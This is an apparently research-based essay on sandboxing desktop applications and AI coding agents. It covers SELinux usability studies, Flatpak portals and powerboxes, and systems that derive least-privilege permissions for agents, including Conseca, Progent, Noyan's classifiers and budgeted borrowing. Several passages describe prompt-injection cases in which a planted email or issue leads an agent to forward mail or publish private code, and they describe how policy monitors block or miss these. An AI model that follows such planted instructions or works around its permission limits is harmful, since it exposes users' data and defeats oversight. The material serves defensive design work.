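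Schreuders and colleagues tried to make confinement easy enough for users to set up themselves. In their model, functionality-based application confinement, the user says what a program is for, such as "Web Browser" or "Game", instead of listing files and ports. Each functionality is a reusable bundle of permissions and can contain smaller bundles, such as "HTTP client". The user can also set its parameters, such as a download directory or the servers that the program may contact. A setup tool examines the program's files and suggests functionalities and parameter values without running the program.

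The researchers compared their implementation, FBAC-LSM, with SELinux and AppArmor. They recruited 46 people, mainly information technology students and members of a Linux group and a security association, and 39 finished. Each used all three systems, in random order, to confine the Opera browser and a Tetris-like game called KSirtet. Opera had to be able to browse, chat and download files. The researchers had turned KSirtet into a simulated Trojan horse that tried to reach passwords, private files and the network.

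Afterwards they tested whether the programs still worked and counted how many of 52 sensitive actions (23 for Opera and 29 for the game) remained possible. Participants also rated each system on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Opera policy created and enforced | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
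| Opera runs under the enforced policy | 3 of 7 | 14 of 25 | 34 of 35 |
| Game policy created and enforced | 2 of 9 | 27 of 38 | 32 of 39 |
| Sensitive actions still possible, on average | 43.0 | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| Average time spent, in minutes | 45.2 | 29.3 | 40.1 |

AppArmor was quickest partly because some people clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. Its tool ran the program and then asked the user to approve what it had done, which is a poor method when the program is a Trojan horse. The game could read the system's file of hashed passwords on 28 of the 38 AppArmor machines. Eleven of the 38 had no enforced policy, so roughly 17 of the 27 people who enforced one had allowed this access. Security professionals and system administrators were among those who missed suspicious behaviour.

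The comparison is less fair to SELinux than the table suggests. One of the researchers had built FBAC-LSM, though participants did not know this. Fedora's existing rules for the game KSirtet also blocked new ones. The command-line message about this conflict was so obscure that most participants missed it, and the researchers discarded 22 people's SELinux results for the game. The averages for sensitive actions cover only the roughly nine people who took part after the researchers found the fault. SELinux policy is also normally written by experts, once for many machines, not by users in an hour.

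The gap in working, enforced policies is too wide for these flaws to explain, and the AppArmor result does not depend on the KSirtet fault. People could say what a program was for much more reliably than they could judge a list of file accesses.

The hard work falls to whoever writes the functionalities, and a mistake in one can affect every policy that uses it. The "Web Browser" functionality mistakenly included Firefox's files, so on 38 of 39 machines Opera could read what the user had typed into forms in Firefox. Correcting the functionality would fix the error in every policy that used it. Among the 23 people who enforced an Opera policy with both systems, AppArmor's policies were tighter, allowing an average of 4.65 of 23 sensitive actions, while FBAC-LSM's allowed 7.83. But Opera ran under only 57% of those AppArmor policies, compared with 96% of the FBAC-LSM ones.

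### Why Android could confine every application

Android has used SELinux since version 4.3, and its policy covers every application. Ordinary apps run in the `untrusted_app` domain, while apps that come with the system run in other domains with different permissions, according to the Android Open Source Project. A banking app and a game can both use `untrusted_app` because neither needs direct access to the camera or the address book. They request access through system services, which check what the user has allowed each app to do. The kernel's policy can therefore be narrow and nearly the same for all ordinary apps.

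Android separates apps with ordinary Linux permissions as well as type enforcement. One rule in Android's documentation lets every app domain read and write files with the type `app_data_file`, which would by itself let the game read the bank's data. The ordinary permission check prevents this because Android gives each app its own Linux user identity and private directory.

Android's designers controlled the interface that developers had to write for. Apps never had a shared home directory containing the user's keys and settings, or a display server that let them read each other's keystrokes. SELinux reinforced boundaries that apps already worked within. Fedora, by contrast, packaged existing programs from many independent projects, whose developers had assumed the programs could use everything their user could. One reader in the LWN discussion argued that no distribution could anticipate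 all the connections users would want between their applications. Android's designers had less need to, because they decided which connections would exist.

### Which obstacles return with agents

A coding agent that works through a shell avoids many of these problems. It needs no windows, clipboard or camera, so a policy can cut it off from the display server and most of the desktop's message traffic. Its makers can adapt it to work within a boundary, as app developers did for Android, whereas Kasprzak had to confine OpenOffice without modifying it. A temporary workspace is also less inconvenient, because the agent can return its work as commits for the user to review. If the kernel refuses a request, the agent can read the error and try something else, though the programs it runs may still crash as elinks did.

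A coding agent presents the same obstacles involving files and helper programs, and some are worse. Running a shell and executing newly written files looked like bad practice in OpenOffice, but a coding agent does both as part of its ordinary work. The user's keys and other projects are still in the same home directory. "Coding agent" could be a functionality, but it would be at least as broad as "Web Browser" and would not distinguish fixing a test from publishing a release. An agent that operates a graphical desktop also faces the obstacles of the shared display and message buses.

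The coding agent has the same problem as an application with an empty "Open" menu when it traces the failing test to a library in a neighbouring project and needs files that nobody brought into the sandbox. A person writing a letter knows which photograph they want, so a trusted file chooser could give the application access to that file alone. But the agent found the library by itself, so its request to open the files isn't evidence that the user wants it to have them.

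## Can access be granted by the user's own choice of a file?

An application can start with access to almost none of the user's files and gain each one when the user chooses it. When someone writing a letter picks a photograph to insert, a trusted service outside the sandbox, which Linux developers call a portal, makes that photograph available to the application. Nobody has to predict which photograph the user will want, and the user doesn't have to answer a separate permission prompt, because they had to choose a photograph anyway.

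Coker (2022), in *restricting desktop applications*, complained that the SELinux policy for desktop applications kept getting larger and seemed unlikely to do much good. As an alternative to adding more rules, he suggested running more applications in sandboxes, with portals giving them access to any outside files the user chooses.

### From the Open dialog to the file

Flatpak, a system for distributing Linux applications, runs each one in a sandbox. Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions*, a guide for people who package applications, recommends portals over blanket file access wherever possible. If a word processor has no file permissions of its own, inserting the photograph works like this:

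1. The user clicks "Insert image", and the word processor requests an Open dialog over the D-Bus message bus. According to Flatpak, the sandbox filters this bus by default, and portals are among the few services that an application may contact.
2. The portal identifies the application from the process that sent the request, so one application cannot pose as another.
3. A dialog opens outside the sandbox. It runs with the user's permissions and can list the whole home directory, but the word processor cannot see the list or the folders the user looks through.
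4. The user selects `beach.jpg` and confirms. If they cancel, the word processor gets nothing.
5. The portal adds the photograph to a special directory inside the sandbox, under a path such as `/run/user/1000/doc/3f2a91c4/beach.jpg`.
6. The word processor receives this path and opens it like any other file. A service outside the sandbox reads the real photograph and passes on its contents. The other photographs in the folder stay out of reach.

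The same mechanism works when the user opens a file from the file manager. Privacy Guides' *Sandboxing Applications on Desktop Linux* gives the example of the media player VLC, which can open a film the user has selected without permission to read the film's folder.

Portals also avoid Hardy's confused deputy problem. When the user selects a file, they both name it and grant access to it, so the application has no authority of its own to misuse.

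### From CapDesk to Flatpak

The idea comes from research on capabilities. CapDesk, an experimental desktop, gave an application access to a file when the user chose it in a trusted dialog called a powerbox. *The Powerbox* (NowhereMan, 2006) describes an application that starts with read-only access to its own libraries and files, and perhaps one network connection or settings directory. It gets all other access through the dialog.

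Polaris, from Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, brought this to Windows XP without changing Windows or the applications. It ran each application in a separate user account with few permissions. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied it to a folder that this account could use, opened the copy in Excel, and kept the copy and the original synchronized. When the user clicked "File Open", Polaris replaced Excel's dialog with its own powerbox.

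Applications also need files that users never pick, such as fonts and shared libraries. CapDesk and Polaris gave each application a fixed set of these, which their developers called an installation endowment.

About 25 Hewlett-Packard employees tried Polaris from June 2005, and one executive used it for several days before anyone told him it was there. Polaris had trouble with spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets, because the user had chosen only one of the files. It also did not restrict network access, so a virus in Excel could still send the open spreadsheet to a competitor.

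*User-Driven Access Control*, by Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, reports that Mac OS X Lion and Windows 8 had adopted the powerbox for choosing files by 2012. In Apple's version, the App Sandbox, developers declare an application's fixed permissions, called entitlements, when they build it. One entitlement lets the application use files that the user selects. The Open dialog runs in a separate process, and selecting a file or folder there adds it to the application's sandbox. Apple eventually required the sandbox for applications in its Mac App Store, which gave developers a reason to adapt their programs. Flatpak has the same kind of dialog, but nobody can make the many independent developers of Linux software use it.

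### Buttons that grant access

Roesner's team extended the approach from files to cameras, location, the clipboard, contacts and other resources. In their prototype operating system, an application can place trusted buttons, called access control gadgets, in its own window. A separate program called a resource monitor controls each kind of resource and draws the buttons for it.

An application that needs a photograph asks the kernel to put a camera button at a chosen place in its window. The application cannot draw over the button or click it. The kernel activates the button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that an application cannot make it appear just as the user is about to press something else. When the user presses the button, the camera monitor immediately takes one picture and gives it to the application. The application never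 controls the camera and cannot save the permission for later. For a video call or navigation, access lasts until the user ends it or closes the application.

The researchers tested a version of this interface that was only partly trustworthy, with 139 participants. An application drew its own copy and paste buttons, and the system displayed each button's real function beside the cursor. Participants fell for 87% of the attacks in which a button's label did not match the cursor text, and 61% said they had not noticed that text. This is a good reason for a portal to draw the entire dialog itself.

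To see how many needs such buttons could cover, the researchers examined 100 popular Android applications from November 2011. They found 143 uses of resources such as the camera, location, text messages and contacts:

| Relation to what the user does | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly follows a user action | 89 | 62% |
| Could run on a schedule the user sets | 11 | 8% |
| Needs permanent access | 12 | 8% |
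| Unrelated to the main purpose, such as advertising | 11 | 8% |
| Unknown | 20 | 14% |

Excluding advertising and unknown uses, 79% of uses directly followed a user action. The result is even better when counted by application, since 91 applications needed only access that followed a user action for their intended functions. Schedules and embedded displays would cover four more, leaving 5% that needed permanent access.

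The researchers estimated the 95% by inspecting the applications, without converting them. They did convert Microsoft Word, using an add-in of about 145 lines, so adapting a large program need not take much code. But the Android survey did not measure access to files. An application could also trick its user into granting access, for example by using location buttons as the circles in a game of tic-tac-toe.

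Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, in *Overhaul*, later designed a form of access control driven by user input for traditional desktop operating systems.

### Folders, saved grants and broad manifests

Access to a single file is often not enough. A media player that receives one film through a portal cannot open the subtitles stored beside it, and a code editor is of little use with one source file. The user can choose a folder instead, but the application can then access everything in it.

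Grants also tend to last longer than the action that justified them. A word processor must be able to reopen the files in its list of recent documents the next day, so macOS lets applications save the permission, and Flatpak can also keep a chosen file available between sessions. After a year, the word processor may have access to hundreds of documents that the user has forgotten. Roesner's team point out that permanent access is difficult to keep minimal because the later uses do not correspond to anything the user does. They proposed extra confirmation before permanent access is granted and a control panel for withdrawing it.

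Many applications avoid the portal. A Flatpak's manifest lists the permissions it receives without any choice by the user, which can include access to the whole home directory. *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* (Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, 2022) examined 283 applications available both as Flatpaks and through Snap, a similar system. In September 2020, 14.1% of the Flatpaks requested the home directory and another 27.6% requested the wider file system. Either permission normally lets an application add a line to the shell's start-up file, which the shell later runs outside the sandbox. So about 42% of these Flatpaks could escape their confinement. Snap's home-directory permission excludes hidden files such as the start-up file, but 9.9% of the Snaps ran with no confinement.

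Packagers were narrowing some of these permissions. The messaging app Signal, for instance, replaced access to the whole home directory with access to a few named folders. By July 2021, 30 Flatpaks had added file permissions, and 27 of them had added narrow ones. These figures are several years old and cover only applications found in both stores, so we can't infer from them how many Flatpaks are too permissive today.

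Manifests can grant too little access as well as too much. Dunlap and his co-authors found 33 applications that could access the user's files under one system but not the other. Among the 32 they could test, the version with access did not need it in 15 cases, and the version without access needed it in the other 17. The Flatpak version of the password manager NordPass, for example, could not import a user's file because its file chooser showed only files inside the sandbox. The user had to move the file there by hand.

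NordPass would have worked if it had called the portal, but the person who packages an application often did not write it and cannot change its code. Changing a shared framework would help many applications at once, but developers of Electron, which Slack and other programs run on, had discussed a suitable file chooser for five years. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion published by Openwall (2020) thought it especially hard to retrofit permissions without breaking programs that were designed to run with all the user's privileges.

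Some resources also lacked a suitable portal when Dunlap and his co-authors wrote. The Flatpak version of GNOME Boxes, which runs virtual machines, could not pass USB devices to them, and document scanners were difficult to support. Without a suitable portal, a packager has to either leave out the function or request a broad permission.

### A desktop sandbox that needs no cooperation

*Application Sandboxing for Linux Desktops* (Brodschelm and Gelderie, 2022) describes an attempt to confine applications that don't support portals. The method imitates type enforcement with ordinary Linux user and group IDs. Each application runs under its own user ID, which serves as its domain, and each kind of file has a group ID, which serves as its type. An application can use a file if its user ID belongs to the file's group. The person at the computer still owns all the files, so programs outside the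 sandbox work as before.

The user can edit the rules without administrator rights. To start another application, an application sends a request to a service outside the sandbox. If the rules allow it, the service starts the second application with that application's own permissions.

The researchers asked 22 students of computer science or electrical engineering to try the prototype, though not all of them answered every question.

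| Task | What happened | Would use the sandbox for this |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a website in Firefox | Nobody noticed the sandbox | 95% |
| Download a PDF, open it in a viewer and save it in "Documents" | 60% had to deal with the sandbox | 76% |
| Create a text file in one editor and reopen it in another | 40% had unexpected errors | 68% |
| Create a folder and give both editors access | 68% said they succeeded | Not reported |

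The researchers traced the errors in the third task to a bug in their prototype and to one editor's use of temporary storage. In the last task, 58% of the students had trouble with the documentation. The students were technically trained, so other people would probably find it even harder to edit the rules for a new folder. With a portal, users would only have to select the folder in a dialog.

The prototype also left the network and D-Bus unrestricted and did not isolate windows on the older X display. Brodschelm and Gelderie could write a profile for a terminal, but they found its access especially difficult to restrict in a meaningful way, because people use terminals to run other programs.

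### What an agent's user can choose

A coding agent with a shell can be used for as many kinds of task as a terminal, but its user can still indicate what a particular task concerns by attaching a bug report or selecting a project folder. A launcher outside the agent can then put those files in the sandbox and keep the user's other files out. The compiler, Git and the test runner belong in the installation endowment, the access the agent receives when it is installed, because it needs them for most projects.

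The launcher has to take the choice directly from the user. If the user types "fix the test in the calendar project" and the model picks the folder, the permission depends on how the model interprets text, and a prompt injection might change that interpretation. Starting the agent from a shell and granting it the current directory is safer, but the user may have been in that directory for another reason. If it is their home directory, the agent also gets their private keys.

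When the coding agent traces the wrong date to the library in the neighbouring project, it could request access to the library through a portal. But the user would not know about the library until the dialog appeared, so the dialog would serve a different purpose from the one in the word processor.

If the dialog opens with the library already selected, the user only has to click "Open", which makes the file chooser a permission prompt. If it opens on the home directory, the user has to search for a folder the agent has already located. They will probably ask the agent for the path and select whatever it suggests. In both cases the choice comes from the agent, and the user can judge it only by examining the work they delegated.

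Asking for each file also teaches users to ignore prompts. Roesner's team argue that this happens because a prompt seems pointless when the user already intends to allow the access. An agent that reads forty files for an ordinary repair could produce forty prompts, and a request caused by prompt injection would look much like the others. The Android figures don't apply to agents because a phone user presses a button for each photograph, while an agent can open hundreds of files after a single request.

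Most of an agent's accesses resemble those of a phone app running in the background. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends authorising background access separately from access that follows a user's action, and suggests that the best time to authorise background access may be when the app starts. For an agent, that would mean the user chooses folders before the work begins.

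Choosing a whole folder replaces the forty prompts with one decision. It covers files that the user could not have named and files that do not exist yet, and the launcher can withdraw the access when the session ends. But the agent also gets everything else in the folder, including any passwords. The choice doesn't restrict where the agent may send the contents, so network access needs a separate limit, as it did in Polaris.

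A user who knows that the calendar project depends on the date library can select both folders at the start and make the library read-only. The agent can then find the fault without asking, and has to ask only if it needs to change the library. With that request, it can show the user the fault and the proposed change, which gives the user much more information to decide with than a request to read an unfamiliar folder.

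A user who doesn't know about the dependency may instead select the parent folder that contains all their projects. This prevents most further questions, but it also exposes the access tokens stored in projects unrelated to the test. The agent's access then depends on how the user arranged their files long before starting it. If the calendar project and its library share a folder of their own, selecting that folder exposes far less.

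## Can the permissions be worked out from the task?

A user who selects folders before the work begins has to guess what the agent will need. Software could make that guess instead, using either a record of what the agent did on earlier tasks or the text of the current request.

### Turning denials into rules

SELinux administrators often build a policy from a record. They run a program in permissive mode, so that the kernel logs violations without blocking them. A tool called `audit2allow` then reads the log and writes the missing rules. Suppose the coding agent reads a settings file with the type `user_config_t`. The tool turns the log entry into a rule:

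```
allow agent_t user_config_t:file read;
```

The administrator reviews the rules, loads them and switches enforcement back on.

Deriving permissions from logs suits a name server, which repeats the same few actions. A week of logs covers nearly everything it does, and an administrator who knows the server can spot a rule that looks out of place.

An agent's log can miss permissions that the agent will need later. If the agent needs a resource in one run out of ten, an administrator has to record 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that need. If the task has ten such needs, independent of each other, the chance of seeing all ten in 29 runs is only about 62%. These figures also assume that every run is of the same task, but the user's next request will be a different one.

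The log also contains accesses that the agent should never have made. If the agent pushed code with a colleague's token while the administrator was recording, `audit2allow` writes a rule that lets the agent read the token again. If a prompt injection succeeded during the recording, the policy also allows the accesses it caused. Because permissive mode doesn't block any access, the log can't show whether the agent would have found a safer route if it had been blocked.

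The administrator is supposed to catch these mistakes in review, but people often miss them. In the study by Schreuders and colleagues, most participants who enforced an AppArmor policy for the game had let the game read the file of hashed passwords. Neverallow rules are more dependable because the policy compiler enforces them no matter how often a forbidden access appears in the log.

Learned rules can also permit more than the agent was observed doing. The rule above covers every file of type `user_config_t`, although the agent read only one, and a coarse type can include a large share of the user's files.

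### Scoring a set of permissions

The alternative is to derive permissions from the request. Suppose the user writes, "Fix the failing date test in the calendar project and push the change," and a model derives permissions from that sentence. The agent then finds that it has to read the date library to understand the fault, and it works around the fault in the calendar project.

| Permission | Granted from the request | Needed in this run | Result |
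|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write the calendar project | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Run the compiler, test runner and Git | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Push to the calendar repository | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Connect to the package index | Yes | No | Over-grant |
| Read the date library | No | Yes | Under-grant |
| Read the user's mail | No | No | Correct |

If *G* is the set of granted permissions and *N* the set that the agent needed, the over-grants are *G* ∖ *N* and the under-grants are *N* ∖ *G*. Researchers often report two ratios:

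precision = |*G* ∩ *N*| ÷ |*G*| = 3/4

recall = |*G* ∩ *N*| ÷ |*N*| = 3/4

The model found three-quarters of the needed permissions, but the agent still can't finish the task as planned. Average recall can therefore be high even when many tasks fail. If a model finds each needed permission with probability 0.95, independently, it finds all of them 81% of the time for a task that needs four, and 60% of the time for a task that needs ten.

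*N* describes one run, because a task can have several minimal sets of permissions. If the agent had upgraded the library, it would have needed the package index.

A request can also state a limit. In *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, one user asks for a batch of vendor payments to be prepared for approval "before any payment is initiated". A system can work out from this that the agent needs to write a draft and must not send money. Few requests are this explicit about what the agent should not do.

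### Language models that write the policy

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a system in which a language model separate from the agent writes a policy for each request. The model receives the request, the documentation of the agent's tools, and any other information the developer has marked as trusted. For each command, it specifies whether the agent may run it, a pattern that the arguments must match, and a reason that a person can check. Ordinary code then compares each command with the policy. If the code denies a command, it returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

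In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent emails about work. The policy lets the agent send mail from Alice to addresses at `work.com` if the subject contains "urgent", and it forbids deleting mail. The code enforces the policy exactly, including any mistakes in it. The published pattern matches `@work.com` anywhere in the recipient's address, so it would also accept `eve@work.com.attacker.example`.

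The researchers tried a prototype on 20 file and email tasks, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and averaged five runs:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 |
| Written by Conseca for each task | 12.0 |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 |

Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This is encouraging, but one planted email and 20 hand-made tasks are weak evidence of security. Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary.

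Conseca writes its policy once, before the work starts, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise the policy as the agent learns more. Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. In one example, a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's latest to-do email lists. The initial policy only lets the agent search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

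Progent treats these two proposals differently. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*.

If the proposed policy *P′* allows any call that the current policy *P* does not, someone has to approve the change. Progent compares the two with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. An email containing injected instructions might lead the model to propose a new permission, but the solver would detect the expansion and Progent would ask for approval.

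The researchers used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent remained about as useful on both. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

These low attack rates came from the policies that the model wrote, not from the approval step, because the researchers imitated a careless user by having the approver accept every expansion. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone cut successful attacks to 2.5%. But AgentDojo is an easy test of a model's ability to write these policies, since few of its tasks require the agent to revise its plan. More open-ended work would probably need approval for a larger share of updates.

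Other systems derive different parts of the policy. MiniScope derives hierarchies of permissions automatically, according to *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026). A hierarchy might record that permission to administer a repository includes permission to read it.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, which uses the user's request to derive limits on the details of a call, such as the account and amount in a bank transfer. If the request does not settle those details, PAuth asks the user. Its benchmark has 100 user tasks and 634 adversarial calls. Some tasks tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and PAuth should open a dialog for these. Rewritten versions put the details in the request, and PAuth should let those run. This division is sensible, but people who write vague requests will see many dialogs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a manipulated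 prompt could lead such a system to derive a broader permission than the user intended.

### Six hundred requests and fifteen permissions

Some of the most detailed measurements of over-grants and under-grants come from a business setting. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes limiting an agent's permissions in three ways:

- A role ceiling fixes the most that an agent working for a given department may hold.
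- A classifier reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- Prohibitions remove dangerous combinations, such as reading the company database while being able to send external email.

The agent receives a permission only if the ceiling includes it, the classifier predicts it, and no prohibition removes it. For example, an engineering agent summarising a page of the company wiki can only read the wiki, although its ceiling contains twelve other permissions.

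To test the design, Noyan created 600 requests for an invented software company with six departments. A language model wrote the requests from the company's policy document, without knowing the list of permissions. A separate call then labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed, out of 15. Separating the two steps kept the model from phrasing requests to suit the labels. An expert reviewed the labels on 60 of the requests. Agreement between the expert and the labels was 0.917 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It rose to 0.967 after disagreements were resolved.

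In the first batch, 46 requests needed a permission outside the department's ceiling. Noyan revised the policy and the dataset until only three did. Real policies have gaps like these, so generating requests is a useful way to find them. But because of the revision, the ceilings probably fit these 600 requests better than they would fit new ones.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger Anthropic model given six examples. Both models gave a confidence score for each permission. The system granted the most dangerous permissions only when confidence was above 0.7, the middle tier above 0.5 and the least dangerous above 0.3.

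| Result on 100 test requests | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with at least one over-grant | 23% | 42% |
| Requests with at least one under-grant | 21% | 11% |
| Average severity of over-grants per request | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| Average precision across permissions | 0.897 | 0.842 |

The severity score counts each over-grant as 3, 2 or 1, depending on its tier. Granting all fifteen permissions to a task that needed none would score 31, so both models came far closer to least privilege than always granting everything would.

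Neither met the standard Noyan had set beforehand, which required under-grants in fewer than 10% of tasks and a precision of at least 0.90. Changing the thresholds did not solve this. Haiku's loosest setting brought under-grants down to 10%, but its precision fell to 0.697. A threshold of 0.8 for every permission reduced RoBERTa's severity score to 0.42, but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. RoBERTa's under-grants were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no single correction would have removed most of them.

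Noyan also measured the share of permissions, weighted by severity, that each limit removed from an agent holding all fifteen. The role ceiling removed 27.9%, and the ceiling and classifier together removed 84.4%. This measure also counts the removal of needed permissions, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The prohibitions had no measurable effect once the classifier had made its selection. Without the classifier, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the permissions in three departments' ceilings, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

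A hundred test requests from one invented company can't establish how well this would work elsewhere. Even for similar requests, the measured under-grant rate was 21%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. More seriously, the labels come from reading the requests, not from watching an agent carry them out. Noyan assumes that tasks do not gradually grow, so a need that appears halfway through, such as the date library, never counts as an under-grant. The permissions are also coarse, since permission to read GitHub does not specify which repositories. The results are good evidence that a small model can identify which services a business request mentions or implies, but they provide little evidence about debugging.

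The system can also run in an observe-only mode, which Noyan compares to SELinux's permissive mode. The agent keeps all the permissions its role allows, and the system logs each call it would otherwise have denied. A company can use this log to see how often the classifier would interrupt real work. Noyan also suggests treating the entries as possible signs of misbehaviour, whereas SELinux's `audit2allow` tool would turn similar entries into permissions.

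### Can models name the files a task needs?

File permissions are harder to predict than a choice among fifteen services. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 realistic terminal tasks. For each task, the model received the instruction and the terminal environment and wrote a policy listing the files the agent could read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and test programs checked whether the task succeeded and whether attacks succeeded.

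Frontier models often left out permissions that the task required while also granting unused or sensitive ones. Zabolotnii takes this as evidence that authority can't be adjusted along a single scale. If a model were only too cautious, a developer could lower its threshold for granting permissions. But when the same policy contains both mistakes, lowering the threshold may grant access to more unneeded files before it grants access to the missing one.

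Giving the models more time to reason did not solve the problem. Each model just made its own kind of mistake more consistently. Some wrote broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others wrote tight policies that prevented the task from being completed.

The researchers had more success when they split the work in two. A model first simulated the task step by step and listed every access it might need. It then checked whether the task justified each entry and whether the file was sensitive. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too restrictive, and attacks succeeded less often with every model tested. The improvement makes sense because a single pass no longer has to both find everything necessary and reject everything unnecessary. But the model still runs the simulation before the work begins, so it can list the date library only if it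 already suspects that library.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trains agents on executable tasks to prefer lower-privilege actions as they work, because the authority a command exercises depends on its arguments, the current state of the system and what the command does. An agent trained this way should make fewer unnecessary requests, but the preference is part of the model and can't replace a limit enforced outside it.

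### Granting more during the task

If a system can't predict every permission a task will need, it can start with fewer and add more later, but it then has to decide when to take them back. *CreepScope* (2026) defines four policies that differ in when they do this. Suppose a workstation offers ten permissions, and a task has three steps that each need one: reading the project, reading the library, and running the push helper. The table shows how many permissions the agent holds at each step under each policy.

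| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | After the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Add on demand, never withdraw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lease each permission for one step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If *Pₜ* is the set of permissions step *t* needs and *Aₜ* is the set the agent holds during that step, the on-demand policy sets *Aₜ* = *Aₜ₋₁* ∪ *Pₜ*, while the lease sets *Aₜ* = *Pₜ*. *CreepScope* keeps the requests the same under all four policies to isolate the effect of how long permissions last. This comparison assumes that the system already knows *Pₜ*. On a real task, an agent may return to the library after every test, and the system must decide each time whether to grant a new lease.

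A lease can instead cover a whole stage of the work. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a reference monitor for coding agents that works from a contract for each task. In its example, the agent must carry a timeout setting from one source file to another. At the start, the agent can use the first file and its test. The contract lists the second file as available on demand, so PORTICO grants access when the agent reaches the stage that needs it and withdraws access when that stage ends. The agent also finds a packaging note that looks relevant, but PORTICO refuses access because the note is outside the task.

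The agent can select permissions that the contract lists but can't create new ones, so a prompt injection can't add to the list. But whoever wrote the contract had to know that the second file would matter, and nobody would have listed the date library before the test ran.

### Letting the agent weigh the cost of a permission

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose giving an agent a small baseline of permissions and letting it borrow others for unforeseen needs, within an envelope set by its owner. Each borrowed permission expires, and holding it uses up a budget that refills slowly. A fixed ceiling forbids certain combinations however much of the budget remains. For example, a session may not combine untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out or make external changes.

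The cost per minute is

*ρ* = *s* × Σ *h* *w*,

where the sum runs over the borrowed permissions. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* is 1 ÷ (1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. It equals 1.5 with one of the three elements above and 3 with two.

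Suppose a coding assistant is fixing a build in a public repository. It reads issues that strangers wrote, so it already has untrusted input and *s* is 1.5. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a way to send data out, which raises *s* to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, borrows write access for another six, and then returns both permissions. Its earlier request raises the rate for the second stage slightly, to 14 units a minute, and the whole task uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

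The agent receives these prices before it chooses an action, whereas Progent and Conseca intervene only after the agent has proposed a call. The agent can therefore compare the prices of two ways of doing the task. It can also see what it is being charged for an unused permission and return that permission early.

We don't yet know whether agents would respond to prices. The paper has no experimental results, and its example comes from a short simulation with illustrative numbers. In the earlier tests by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, labels showing each tool's privilege mainly delayed the choice of an over-privileged tool on most models, so information alone may have a limited effect. An agent might also save its budget by leaving the task unfinished. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose testing visible costs with and without an enforced budget to show how much of any benefit comes from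 the information.

The enforced limits apply even if the agent ignores the prices. In a simulated attack, an issue contains instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out. The ceiling then blocks publication, because the session has already combined untrusted input with private data. The budget only reduces how much the agent can read and for how long. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop legitimate work, and the prices might reveal which resources are sensitive.

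If the agent keeps borrowing the same permission across tasks, the system suggests adding it to the baseline. This resembles `audit2allow`, but the owner decides each case. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa stress that frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission, but not that it is safe for the agent to hold it permanently.

### What may the policy model read?

Text can mislead a model that derives permissions in the same way it can mislead the agent the model limits. If the model reads test output containing an instruction to install a package from an unfamiliar address, it may conclude that the task requires access to that address. The usual defense is to give the model only trusted text and set a fixed ceiling on what it can grant. For example, Conseca's policy model never receives the contents of incoming email. In Noyan's design, a misled classifier can grant no more than the role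 ceiling, minus the prohibited combinations.

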